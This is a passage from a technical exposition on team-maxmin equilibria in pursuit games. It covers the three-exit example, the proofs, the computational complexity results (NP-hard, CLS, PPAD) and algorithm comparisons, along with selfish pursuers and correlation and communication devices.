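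The same argument shows that the game has exactly six team-maxmin profiles, because any of the three exits can be the shared one and the pursuers can then divide the other two in two ways. An average of two optimal profiles can be worse than either. If both pursuers average the two roles in the last row and play (0.309, 0.309, 0.382), the guarantee falls to 0.523. In a convex program, every point between two optimal solutions is also optimal, so this program is not convex.

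The optimal probabilities are also irrational, although every payoff is 0 or 1. A linear program with rational inputs always has a rational solution if it has one at all, so no single linear program built from the payoff table can have these probabilities as its only solution. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, give an example identical to the three-exit game with each pursuer limited to two exits. They also prove that irrational probabilities are never needed when two pursuers face an evader with only two actions and the payoffs are 0 and 1, and that the team's best guarantee is then always 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 1. With three different payoffs, irrational probabilities can be needed even if the evader has only two actions. Hansen and colleagues' example of that case contains a sign error, which Basilico, Celli and colleagues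 (2017) correct in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*. In the corrected game, the team's value is 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343.

### Why the solution is a Nash equilibrium

Von Stengel and Koller proved that every team-maxmin profile is part of a Nash equilibrium. This is not obvious, because the profile solves the team's problem alone and does not include a strategy for the evader. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) gives a version of the proof that also covers games with infinitely many strategies. In outline, the proof goes as follows.

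Let *x*\* be a team-maxmin profile for *k* pursuers and *v*\* its guarantee. For any other profile *x*′, let *S*(*x*′, *y*) be the sum of the team's payoffs over *k* separate trials in which the evader plays *y* and, in trial *i*, only pursuer *i* switches from *x*\* to *x*′. Each trial contains only one new strategy, so *S* has no products of new strategies and is linear in *x*′. The ordinary minimax theorem therefore applies to a two-player game with payoff *S*.

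In that game, *x*\* guarantees *kv*\*. Suppose some *x*′ guaranteed a larger amount, *g*. Let every pursuer in the original game keep the old strategy with probability 1 − *ε* and independently use the new one with probability *ε*. To first order in *ε*, at most one pursuer switches, and the team's new guarantee is at least

*v*\* + *ε*(*g* − *kv*\*) − (a constant) × *ε*²

The last term accounts for cases where two or more pursuers switch at once. For small enough *ε*, the gain in the middle term outweighs it, and the team can guarantee more than *v*\*. This contradicts the choice of *x*\*, so *x*\* is optimal in the game with payoff *S*.

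Let *y*\* be an optimal strategy for the evader in the same game. If one pursuer changes strategy, only one of the trials changes, so no pursuer can gain against *y*\* by changing strategy alone. If all pursuers play *x*\*, then *S* is *k* times the original payoff, so the evader cannot gain by changing strategy either. The pair (*x*\*, *y*\*) is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

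The team-maxmin equilibrium is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team. In any Nash equilibrium, the evader plays a best response, so the team receives exactly what its strategy guarantees, and no product strategy guarantees more than *v*\*. Other Nash equilibria can be worse for the team, sometimes much worse.

In the three-exit game, the evader's strategy follows from the condition that neither pursuer can gain by changing strategy alone. The first pursuer uses both A and C, so both must give the team the same chance of capture. Going to A adds the evader's probability of choosing A to that chance, because the second pursuer is never there. Going to C adds only 0.618 times the evader's probability of choosing C, because the second pursuer is already there the rest of the time. The evader must therefore choose A 0.618 times as often as C and, by the same reasoning for the second pursuer,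 B 0.618 times as often as C. This gives probabilities of about 0.276 for A, 0.276 for B and 0.447 for the shared exit C, even though all three exits are equally well guarded.

The theorem also holds for several evaders who do not coordinate with each other. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) reports that a team-maxmin equilibrium in such games can still be converted efficiently into a Nash equilibrium.

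### What "unique" means

Papers often describe the TME as unique except in degenerate cases. The team's value is always unique, since a maximum can have only one value, and *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) calls this "a compelling antidote to the equilibrium selection problem". The strategies may not be unique, but Zhang and An explain that several TMEs can exist only when the payoff table has special entries, such as ties that a small change would break.

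Such ties are common in pursuit games. If a capture at C were worth slightly more than one at A or B, only the two profiles in which the pursuers share C would remain optimal, and these differ only in which pursuer takes which role. Two identical police cars can always swap roles, so if an optimal profile gives them different roles, swapping them produces a second optimal profile.

Although the pursuers randomise independently during the chase, they must agree beforehand on which strategy each will use. Unlike the two sides of a two-player zero-sum game, they cannot safely take their strategies from different solutions. If each pursuer in the three-exit game works out a solution alone, both might arrive at (0.618, 0, 0.382). Neither would then ever go to B, and the guarantee would be zero.

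### The minimax theorem fails

So far the team has committed to its strategy first, and the evader has replied. Suppose instead that the evader commits first and the team knows the evader's probabilities. The pursuers then go to the two exits the evader is most likely to choose, and they succeed with probability at least 2/3. The evader can keep this probability to exactly 2/3 by choosing uniformly.

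The lower value of the game, or maxmin, is thus about 0.618, and the upper value, or minmax, is 2/3. These would be equal in a two-player game by the minimax theorem, but here the side that commits second gains almost five percentage points.

The upper value equals the value of the game in which one player controls both pursuers, and this holds for any team against a single evader. Once the evader's probabilities are fixed, some pure combination of actions is a best response for the team. Playing it involves no randomising, so the pursuers lose nothing by having to randomise independently. That requirement hurts the team only when the team itself has to be unpredictable.

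The evader's equilibrium strategy therefore protects it only against changes by one pursuer at a time. Against (0.276, 0.276, 0.447), neither pursuer can raise the team's payoff above 0.618 by changing alone, but if both change together and go to A and C, they succeed with probability 0.724. The evader can best protect itself from such joint changes by choosing the exits equally often. That strategy is not in equilibrium with the profile in the last row of the table, because the first pursuer could raise the capture probability to 2/3 by always going to A. No strategy of the evader holds the team to 0.618 against every product strategy.

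Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, proves the failure with a game that has a larger gap. Two teammates and an opponent each turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins only if all three match. The game can be read as a chase with two exits in which capture requires both pursuers. If the team commits first, it can secure only 1/4, because the two pursuers must be unpredictable and still end up in the same place. If the opponent commits first, the team can secure 1/2. Farina suggests some care in using the word "equilibrium" for a concept that lacks the minimax property.

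### How hard it is to compute

For a team that must randomise independently, finding the optimum from the full payoff table is NP-hard, even with two pursuers and payoffs of 0 and 1. Borgs and colleagues proved that even approximating the value to within 3/*m*² is NP-hard in a game where each of the three players has *m* actions. With a hundred actions, that is an error of 0.0003, which might be too small to matter in practice.

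Hansen and colleagues prove that approximating the value remains NP-hard even with a much larger error of 1/*m*^*δ*, for any fixed *δ* above 0, such as 1/*m*^0.1. They copy every action many times, which makes *m* much larger without changing the value of the game. With enough copies, an error of 1/*m*^*δ* for the enlarged game's *m* is within 3/*m*² for the original game's *m*. A fast algorithm for the enlarged games would therefore also solve Borgs and colleagues' hard games.

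The argument doesn't work for an error that stays fixed as the game grows, such as 0.01. For that case Hansen and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, with an exponent that grows only with the logarithm of *m*. They left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

The number of evader actions also matters. If one pursuer's strategy is fixed, the other pursuer is in an ordinary two-player game with the evader. By a theorem of Shapley and Snow, a player in such a game has an optimal strategy that uses no more actions than the opponent has, so if the evader has *r* actions, each pursuer needs at most *r*. Hansen and colleagues try all sets of that size, which takes polynomial time for fixed *r*. The exponent grows with *r*, and they give evidence that it has to. This method suits a game where the evader picks one of a few exits, but it is impractical when the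 evader picks a whole route, because there are far too many routes.

These hardness results cover any payoff table, including those where the pursuers succeed together but neither would alone. When one pursuer is enough for a capture, the table has more structure, and the general theorems do not by themselves show that these games are equally hard.

*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) compares finding a TME with finding any Nash equilibrium, which is easier because the equilibrium need not be the best one for the team. For a team against one adversary, finding any Nash equilibrium is complete for the class CLS. For two teams of two or more players each, it is complete for the class PPAD, as it is in general games. Problems in these classes always have a solution, and researchers do not believe that they are NP-hard, but nobody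 knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them.

Computing a TME is harder still in games with many moves, where *Team Belief DAG* (2022) shows that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there a plan that works against every reply?"

### Four algorithms and how well they do

Basilico and colleagues compared four methods on games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, with up to four team members and one adversary. They generated a hundred games of each size and allowed an hour for each.

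Basilico and colleagues applied BARON, a commercial global optimiser, directly to the non-convex program. BARON tracks the best solution found so far and an upper bound on the team's value. If it stops early, the gap between the two is the most by which the solution can fall short of the optimum. For two pursuers, BARON usually found the optimum with up to 15 actions each. With up to 130 actions each, its solutions were on average worth at least 70% of the upper bound. At 140 actions the bound became too loose to be useful, and the largest games did not fit in memory.

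Support enumeration, a quasi-polynomial algorithm by Hansen and colleagues, relies on a theorem by Lipton and Young. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can choose uniformly from some list of about ln *m*/(2*ε*²) actions, with repeats allowed, and lose at most *ε*. One can replace the pursuers' optimal strategies with such lists one at a time, and the algorithm tries all combinations of lists.

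For the three-exit game and an error of 0.1, the formula that Basilico and colleagues use gives lists of 55 entries. Each pursuer has 1,596 possible lists, which makes about 2.5 million pairs. The result is much better than the guarantee because 34/55 happens to be very close to the golden ratio's 0.618. With ten actions per player, the same error requires more than 2⁸⁷ combinations. In the tests, the method finished with a meaningful error bound only for games of up to 20 actions with two pursuers and up to five actions with three or four.

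The reconstruction algorithm finds an optimal joint strategy by linear programming, then turns it into a product strategy. One pursuer plays each action with the same probability as in the joint strategy. Every other pursuer chooses uniformly among the actions that the joint strategy assigns to them with positive probability. The algorithm tries this with each pursuer as the one who keeps the original probabilities, and uses the best result. If there are *k* pursuers with *m* actions each and no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least 1/*m*^(*k* − 1) of the joint strategy's value.

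Schulman and Vazirani show that letting every pursuer copy the frequencies of the joint strategy gives no bound on the loss. They instead construct a product strategy that flattens each pursuer's frequencies and plays every combination with at least 1/*m*^(*k* − 1) of its probability under the joint strategy, the same factor that Basilico and colleagues obtain.

In the three-exit game, reconstruction can give different results for joint strategies with the same value. Suppose the joint strategy chooses with equal probability among "A and B", "B and C" and "C and A", where the first letter is the first pursuer's exit. Each pursuer then visits all three exits equally often, and reconstruction gives 0.556. If the last combination is "A and C" instead, the first pursuer never goes to C and the second never goes to A, and reconstruction gives only 0.5.

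Iterated linear programming improves one pursuer's strategy at a time. For each pursuer in turn, it holds the others' strategies fixed, which makes the problem linear, and solves it. It then adopts the single change that helps most and repeats. The guarantee never falls, but the process can stop at a profile that only a joint change would improve. If it starts at the uniform profile in the three-exit game, it stays there, with a guarantee of 0.556. From any pure profile, it stops after two changes with a guarantee of 0.6, at the profile in the third row of the table above or one of its mirror images. Basilico and colleagues therefore restart it from many random profiles.

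| Method | Guarantee | Three-exit game | Random games, two pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global optimisation | Exact, given enough time | 0.618 | Usually exact up to 15 actions |
| Support enumeration | Within a chosen error *ε* | 0.618 for *ε* = 0.1 | Too slow beyond 20 actions |
| Reconstruction | At least 1/*m*^(*k* − 1) of the optimum | 0.5 or 0.556 | Over 80% of BARON's result |
| Iterated linear programming | At least 1/*m*^*k* from a uniform start, none from a pure start | 0.556 or 0.6 | Close to BARON's result |

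Both of the faster methods do far better in these tests than in the worst case, and, at least with two pursuers, they improve as the number of actions grows. Basilico and colleagues suggest that large games are more likely to have equilibria with few actions, which are easier to find. The random payoffs probably help too. With many actions, almost any strategy that spreads probability widely over them gets close to the average payoff against every reply, so a suboptimal choice loses little. A pursuit on a road network is different, because most combinations of guard posts miss most routes.

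### Adding strategies step by step

All four methods need the full payoff table, which is often too large to write down. For two-player games, the usual remedy is incremental strategy generation, also known as the double oracle method. It solves a small game with only a few actions per player, then computes each player's best response among all actions. It adds these responses to the small game and repeats until neither player's best response is new.

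Zhang and An show that for a team this procedure always reaches a Nash equilibrium but may miss the TME. In their example, two teammates and an adversary each choose 1 or 2. The team earns 10 if the teammates choose differently and the adversary matches the second teammate, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the small game contains only action 1 for the first teammate and action 2 for the other two players. The adversary's best response is to play 1, which reduces the team's payoff to 0. Neither teammate can then raise the payoff alone, so the procedure stops, even though the TME would give the team 2.5.

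Zhang and An prove with another example that adding the team's joint best response is not enough to fix this. Once the small game's TME is a Nash equilibrium of the full game, their algorithm looks for combinations outside the small game that would give the team more than the current value against at least one of the adversary's listed actions. It adds all of them and starts again. If there are none, or if adding them leaves the value unchanged, the current solution is a TME of the full game.

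This test excludes little when the payoff is 1 for a capture and 0 for an escape, because unless capture is already certain, every combination that intercepts even one of the evader's listed routes passes. Zhang and An reduce the work with a second algorithm, CISGT, which first solves the easier game with joint strategies. The actions it finds there form the initial small game. The value of the joint-strategy game is an upper bound on what independent pursuers can achieve, so CISGT can stop once its own solution is close enough to that bound.

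CISGT was tested, with an allowed error of 0.05, on one-shot interdiction games with two officers, each of whom guards one edge from a separate part of a random grid network. On the smallest networks, with 16 vertices, listing all strategies and solving the full game took 0.3 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for CISGT. On networks of 100 vertices, CISGT took 57 seconds, while the full game did not fit in memory.

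In the same experiments on networks, plain incremental generation lost between 26% and 56% of the value that CISGT achieved, and reconstruction from a joint strategy lost between 38% and 87%. Reconstruction lost far more than it did in Basilico and colleagues' random games, so the results from those games are a poor guide to its quality in pursuit.

Zhang and An solved the full game with a method from another of their papers, *Computing Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020), which deals with games of many moves. The method replaces the products of probabilities with a mixed-integer linear approximation, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and refines it to any desired accuracy. *Correlation-Based Algorithm for Team-Maxmin Equilibrium in Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Subrahmanian, 2022) gives another algorithm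 for such games.

More recent work has mostly moved from the TME to related problems. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* replaces the TME with a concept for teammates whose payoffs differ, and finds that computing the team's best such equilibrium is also NP-hard in general. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the difficulty of computing the TME has led researchers to focus on teams that can coordinate their random choices before play.

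## Ordinary Nash equilibrium: stable play that can fail the team

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This condition covers every change available to the evader, who has no partners, but it does not rule out improvements that require two pursuers to change strategy together. A team can therefore be in equilibrium and still play badly.

Suppose all three players in the three-exit game choose an exit uniformly and independently. The pursuers then catch the evader with probability 5/9 wherever it goes. A pursuer who changes strategy alone doesn't change this probability, because neither the evader nor the other pursuer favours any exit, so this is an equilibrium. But if both pursuers change together, one always going to A and the other always to B, they catch an evader who still chooses uniformly with probability 2/3.

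Checking every combination of exits the pursuers might use gives thirteen equilibria with three different payoffs. The table shows one equilibrium for each payoff, and the other ten are the last two rows with exits or pursuers swapped.

| First pursuer | Second pursuer | Evader | Team's payoff | Payoff if both pursuers change together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.556 | 0.667 |
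| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.618, 0, 0.382) | (0, 0.618, 0.382) | (0.276, 0.276, 0.447) | 0.618 | 0.724 |

The last row is the team-maxmin equilibrium.

### How bad an equilibrium can be

Basilico and colleagues measure this loss with the price of anarchy, the team's payoff in its best equilibrium divided by its payoff in its worst. In the three-exit game the ratio is 0.618/0.556, or about 1.11. They prove that the ratio can be infinite even with two teammates, one adversary and two actions each.

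Their example is in effect the penny game, a chase with two exits in which the pursuers capture the evader only if both choose the evader's exit. In the best equilibrium, everyone randomises evenly between the exits and the team succeeds with probability 1/4. In the worst, both pursuers go to A and the evader goes to B, so the team gets 0. Capture would be certain if both pursuers switched to B, but one switching alone would achieve nothing, so neither has a reason to switch.

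The ratio makes sense only if an escape is worth 0, because it then compares probabilities of capture. With payoffs of +1 and −1, the same two equilibria are worth −0.5 and −1.

The worst case also depends on capture needing two pursuers. If one is enough, no equilibrium is worse for the team than a chase with a single pursuer, because any pursuer could switch to its best solo strategy and the others' presence cannot reduce the chance of capture. Every equilibrium of the three-exit game therefore gives the team at least 1/3.

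This guarantee does not help when a lone pursuer cannot catch the evader. Konstantinidis and Kehagias prove that on every graph with a cop number of 2 or more, two cops and a robber have an equilibrium without capture from some starting position, even if the cops share the reward equally. On a cycle of four vertices, for example, both cops start on one vertex and the robber starts on the opposite one. Each cop's strategy is to stay put while the cops are together and to move towards the other cop if they are separated. If one cop sets off after the robber, the other follows, and the pair moves like a single cop, whom the robber can avoid forever. Neither cop gains by changing strategy alone, although two cops could easily catch the robber by coordinating.

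That equilibrium relies on the second cop planning a bad response to a move the first cop never makes. If the first cop did set off, the second would do better to stay, because the robber would then have no vertex out of both cops' reach. A stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires sensible play after every possible move. On this cycle, it rules out the failure when the cops share the reward equally. In the penny game, the players move once and simultaneously, so the stricter concept rules out no further equilibria.

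### Choosing among equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, the players must settle on the same one. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. It is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game, but pursuers who take their strategies from different equilibria can leave an exit unguarded, as in the earlier three-exit game.

Pursuers who cannot tell their roles apart are limited further, because they must play the same strategy. An example is two police cars running the same program, with no call sign or other difference that the program could use. If *q* is the smallest probability that the strategy gives to any exit, the team's guarantee is 1 − (1 − *q*)². Since *q* can be at most 1/3, the uniform equilibrium is the best they can do, and the lack of assigned roles lowers the team's guarantee from 0.618 to 0.556.

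A unique team-maxmin equilibrium settles the selection problem and lets a security planner predict the attacker's behaviour, as Basilico and colleagues note. But it can be hard to tell whether a game has a selection problem. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) consider games between two teammates and one adversary. They prove that it is NP-hard to distinguish games whose approximate equilibria all lie close together from games that have two approximate equilibria far apart.

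### The complexity of finding any equilibrium

Finding the team's best equilibrium is NP-hard, but one might settle for any equilibrium. Every finite game has one, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. Complexity theorists instead classify search problems like this by the argument that guarantees a solution exists.

- PPAD contains problems whose solutions exist by a fixed-point argument. A typical one gives the start of a path in an enormous directed graph and asks for the end of some path. The path must end somewhere, but following it can take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.
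- PLS contains problems whose solutions exist because a series of improvements must stop. One example is to split a graph's vertices into two groups so that moving any single vertex would not increase the total weight of the edges between them.
- CLS, short for continuous local search, contains the problems for which both arguments work. Fearnley and colleagues proved that it is exactly the overlap of PPAD and PLS.

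According to *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, the evidence that PPAD and CLS contain hard problems comes from cryptography, because a fast algorithm for those problems would break assumptions that cryptographers rely on.

For a team against one adversary, *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* proved in 2023 that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium belongs to CLS. In an approximate equilibrium with error *ε*, no player can gain more than *ε* by changing strategy alone. Membership in PPAD was already clear from general results on Nash equilibria, so the new work was to find a quantity that keeps improving. The proof uses an algorithm with three steps:

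1. The evader plays a best response to the pursuers' current strategies.
2. Each pursuer separately shifts a little probability towards actions that do better against that response.
3. A linear program computes a strategy for the evader to go with the pursuers' new strategies. If the result is an equilibrium to within *ε*, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

The linear program finds the evader's probabilities by minimising a sum over the pursuers. Each pursuer's term is the best payoff it could obtain for the team by changing its strategy alone.

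The proof measures progress with the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the team's guarantee. The guarantee itself has kinks where the evader's best response changes, and a step across a kink can lower it. The envelope at a profile *x* is the maximum, over all profiles *y*, of the guarantee at *y* minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between *x* and *y*. Until the algorithm stops, each step raises the envelope by at least an amount of order *ε*⁴. Since the envelope is bounded, the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the size of the game divided by *ε*⁴.

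This does not solve the harder problem of finding the team-maxmin equilibrium, because the algorithm can stop at any profile where small changes bring no first-order gain. Von Stengel and Koller's proof that a team-maxmin profile is part of an equilibrium uses the same property, so it also applies to profiles that have this property but are far from optimal.

The uniform profile in the three-exit game is one of these. If the first pursuer raises the probability of exit *i* by *d*ᵢ and the second lowers it by the same amount, the probability of capture at that exit becomes 5/9 + *d*ᵢ². With changes of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 across the three exits, the guarantee rises from 0.556 to 0.566. The equilibrium condition does not rule out this improvement, because it is second order and requires both pursuers to shift their probabilities in opposite directions.

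### An adversary who makes teammates copy each other

The 2023 proof that the problem is as hard as anything in CLS relied on games with many players and does not cover small teams. Two teammates without an adversary can find an equilibrium by looking up the largest payoff in their table, so any difficulty for a team of two must come from the adversary.

Anagnostides and colleagues supplied the missing proof in 2025. They started from a result by Ghosh and Hollender about games in which two players have identical payoffs and interchangeable roles. Finding an equilibrium of such a game is easy, but finding one in which both players use the same strategy is CLS-complete. Their proof adds an adversary who punishes the two players for using different strategies.

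Suppose the team receives 2 if its members choose different actions and 1 if they choose the same one. Without an adversary, they would choose different actions. Now give the adversary a safe action and, for each team action, a bet that the first teammate uses it more often than the second and a bet on the reverse. Whichever it chooses, the adversary loses the amount the team receives. The safe action adds 2 to the adversary's payoff. With the proof's accuracy parameter set to 0.01, a bet adds 200 times the difference between the teammates' probabilities of using that action, which is negative if the bet is wrong.

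If the teammates' probabilities differ by more than 0.02, the right bet gives the adversary more than 4, so the adversary prefers it. But either teammate could then cancel the bets by copying the other, so in equilibrium their strategies must be nearly the same. The proof then shows that the adversary chooses the safe option almost all the time as the accuracy parameter shrinks. The safe option's payoff is the same whatever the teammates do, so it doesn't affect their choices, and they in effect play the original game with nearly identical strategies. Here each teammate plays each of its two actions half the time, and the team gets 1.5 from the original game instead of 2. In general, a fast algorithm for two teammates and one adversary would find the equilibria that Ghosh and Hollender proved hard to find.

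The payoffs in this construction are polymatrix, meaning they are sums of terms that each involve only two players. The three-exit game lacks this structure because its payoff depends on all three positions at once. A second pursuer at the evader's exit adds nothing if the first is already there. The theorem therefore settles the complexity of team games in general but does not show that pursuit games are among the hard ones.

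In the three-exit game, the team-maxmin equilibrium has irrational probabilities, but the equilibria worth 5/9 and 0.6 have rational ones. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a team game with rational payoffs that has no rational equilibrium. It has two teammates, one adversary and two actions per player. In its only equilibrium, one teammate's probabilities are (3 − √3)/6 and (3 + √3)/6, or about 0.211 and 0.789. An algorithm that outputs ordinary fractions can therefore only approximate the equilibrium of such a game.

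### What changes with a second evader

With two or more players on both sides, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as Anagnostides and colleagues proved in June 2026.

| Players | Complexity of finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time, exact |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete, but time polynomial in 1/*ε* is enough |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete, and even time polynomial in 1/*ε* is unlikely |

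The 2023 algorithm works because there is only one evader. Once the pursuers have chosen their strategies, the evader's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so its best response is easy to compute. The payoff the pursuers can guarantee themselves depends only on their own strategies, and they can increase it step by step. A linear program can then find an evader strategy that completes the equilibrium.

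Two evaders who randomise independently create the same difficulty as the pursuers, because the payoff contains products of their probabilities and linear programming no longer applies. If these games had some other efficiently computable measure of progress, finding an equilibrium would be in PLS as well as PPAD. All of PPAD would then lie inside CLS, which complexity theorists do not expect.

The 2026 proof constructs games whose equilibria simulate the gates of a logical circuit, again using penalties to make teammates copy each other. It leaves open how hard the problem is when the allowed error stays fixed, say at 0.01, while the game grows.

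Adding evaders does not always make the problem harder. If the evaders can correlate their moves, they can be treated as a single evader whose number of actions grows exponentially with the number of evaders. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* studies evaders whose choices do not affect one another's payoffs. In polymatrix games, the problem then stays in CLS because each evader's best response can still be computed separately. The paper gives an algorithm whose running time grows as 1/*ε*² rather than 1/*ε*⁴.

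### Chases of many rounds

The results so far cover games in which each player chooses once. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to discounted games of unlimited length, which include pursuit on a graph. In its algorithm, each pursuer adjusts its own move probabilities in every state, the evader plays a best response, and the two steps repeat. A linear program then computes the evader's equilibrium strategy. The proof is harder than for one-shot games because the players' choices also determine which states they reach.

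The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the total number of actions, 1/(1 − *γ*) and 1/*ε*, where *γ* is the discount factor. The total number of actions is summed over the players, so four pursuers on a street grid, with five moves each, add 20 actions. A single player controlling all four would have to consider 625 joint moves. However, the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of pursuers.

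The number of steps in the analysis grows as 1/*ε*⁴, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies it by 10,000. In linear programming, the running time depends on log(1/*ε*), so an extra digit adds only a modest amount of work. Kalogiannis and colleagues explain that a team game is unlikely to have an algorithm of that kind, since it would solve every problem in CLS in polynomial time.

The guaranteed number of steps is also far too large to be useful. It grows with the eighth power of the number of states and the twelfth power of 1/(1 − *γ*). With a discount factor of 0.95 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives more than 10⁶⁵ steps for the 49-vertex grid that Kumar and colleagues solved in 56 seconds with a single player controlling both pursuers. This is a worst-case bound, and the algorithm may need far fewer steps in practice. But the theorem is a contribution to complexity theory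 and does not guarantee that pursuers can find an equilibrium on a real map.

### Pursuers who care who makes the capture

All these results assume that the pursuers want the same thing. Konstantinidis and Kehagias give an example in which the cops are selfish. The robber stands on a path between two cops, and a side road branches off the path between him and the first cop. If both cops head straight for the robber, the second cop catches him on turn 5. But if the first cop steps back instead, the robber escapes down the side road, and the first cop catches him on turn 13.

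Suppose the cop who makes the capture gets three quarters of the reward and the other gets one quarter. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the first cop's payoff is 0.25 × 0.9⁵ = 0.148 if he cooperates and 0.75 × 0.9¹³ = 0.191 if he delays. His delay cuts the team's total from 0.590 to 0.254. He gains by delaying whenever the discount factor is above about 0.87, so in that range the fastest joint plan is not an equilibrium.

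Two remedies work on graphs with a cop number of 2. If the discount factor is below the ratio of the smaller share to the larger, here 1/3, a cop loses more from even one turn of delay than it gains from the credit, so the fastest joint plan is an equilibrium. For more patient cops, Konstantinidis and Kehagias use threats to construct an equilibrium in which the robber is captured. Each cop follows the joint plan unless the other departs from it, then switches to whatever hurts the other cop most, even if that helps the robber.

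*Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players*, from December 2025, shows what can go wrong if a planner ignores such differences. The example is based on the game of chicken. Each of two teammates can dare or hold back, and one of the adversary's actions is always best, so only the teammates' choices matter:

| Payoffs to first and second teammate | Second dares | Second holds back |
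|---|---|---|
| First dares | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| First holds back | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

A planner who assumes a shared payoff replaces the payoffs 7 and 2 with their average, 4.5 each. The best plan then seems to be for both teammates to hold back, for a total of 12. In the real game, each teammate would rather dare if the other holds back, because daring gives 7 instead of 6. If both dare, they get nothing. The paper treats this zero as the result of the planner's mistake, but it is only the worst possible result. If just one teammate dares, the total is still 9.

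The paper's alternative is the co-opetition equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of moves and privately tells each teammate which move to make. No teammate can gain by disobeying, and the adversary plays a best response to the team's joint strategy. In the example, the mediator can tell both teammates to hold back half the time, only the first to dare a quarter of the time, and only the second to dare the remaining quarter. A teammate told to hold back expects 4.67 from either move, so has no reason to disobey. The team's total is 10.5, compared with at most 9.33 in any Nash equilibrium.

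Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with a mediator. The proof takes any two-player game, makes one player the adversary and the other a team member, and adds a second team member who has only one action and whose payoff makes all three payoffs sum to zero. The new game is formally a zero-sum game between a team and an adversary, but solving it solves the original game. The difficulty comes entirely from conflicting interests within the team, since a team with a shared payoff and a mediator could use linear programming.

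Linear programming still works when teammates' payoffs differ, provided that each teammate's payoff rises and falls in proportion to the team's whenever that teammate changes action. Two officers who always split the credit 70 to 30, whoever makes the arrest, meet this condition, and a planner can treat them as one player if they can coordinate their moves. A bonus for the officer who makes the arrest can violate the condition, because an officer may then gain by delaying a capture that the team wants at once.

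## What a shared random draw and communication are worth

Pursuers who share a payoff can improve on independent play in two ways. They can agree before the chase on a random draw that the evader does not see, and they can tell each other during the chase what they have seen. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, model each as a device that advises the pursuers, and define a solution concept for it.

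### The two devices

In a game of many moves, a player often cannot tell several situations apart. For example, a pursuer may not know whether the evader turned left or right behind a building. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set. A plan specifies one move for each of a player's information sets.

A correlation device acts once, before play. It draws a combination of plans, one per pursuer, from a fixed probability distribution and gives each pursuer their plan. Police could implement one by keeping a printed list of numbered combinations in every car and sharing a secret, randomly drawn number that picks the combination.

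A communication device works throughout the game. Whenever a pursuer must move, they report their current information set, and the device draws a recommended move. The probabilities may depend on everything the teammates have reported so far and on all earlier recommendations. A control room with a radio link to every car is close to such a device.

A TMECor is a Nash equilibrium in which the pursuers follow the plans from a correlation device. A TMECom is a Nash equilibrium in which they follow the recommendations of a communication device and report truthfully. In both cases, the device must also use the probabilities that are best for the team, which the Nash condition alone does not ensure. In the three-exit game, for example, a device that sent each pursuer independently to a uniformly random exit would produce the equilibrium worth 5/9. Neither device needs extra rules against lying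 or disobedience, because a pursuer who lowers the team's payoff lowers their own by the same amount.

### Why the values are ordered

A communication device can imitate any correlation device. It draws a combination of plans at the start and answers each pursuer's report with the move in that pursuer's plan, ignoring what the others have reported. A correlation device can imitate independent pursuers by drawing each pursuer's plan separately. Each imitation gives the same probability of capture against every evader strategy, and therefore the same guarantee. The team's value in the TMECom is therefore at least as high as in the TMECor, where it is at least as high as in the TME.

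All three values are equal under perfect information, where players move one at a time and see everything that has happened. As in classical cops and robber, backward induction then gives a team acting as one player an optimal strategy that uses no randomness. Each pursuer can see the position and look up its move in that strategy, so independent pursuers can achieve the TMECom value.

When players move simultaneously, a shared random draw can help the pursuers even if everyone sees the whole board. Communication then adds nothing, because pursuers with the same information can already use the shared draw to play any joint strategy.

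Communication matters when the pursuers see different things. A communication device pools their observations, and *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* points out that the team's value therefore equals that of an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. Celli and Gatti compute a TMECom by linear programming in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, whereas finding a TMECor is NP-hard.

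### A coin and a spotter in the three-exit game

With a correlation device, the pursuers in the three-exit game can draw a random pair of exits and guarantee a value of 2/3, compared with 0.618 if they randomise independently. Basilico and colleagues call the ratio of these values, here about 1.08, the price of uncorrelation.

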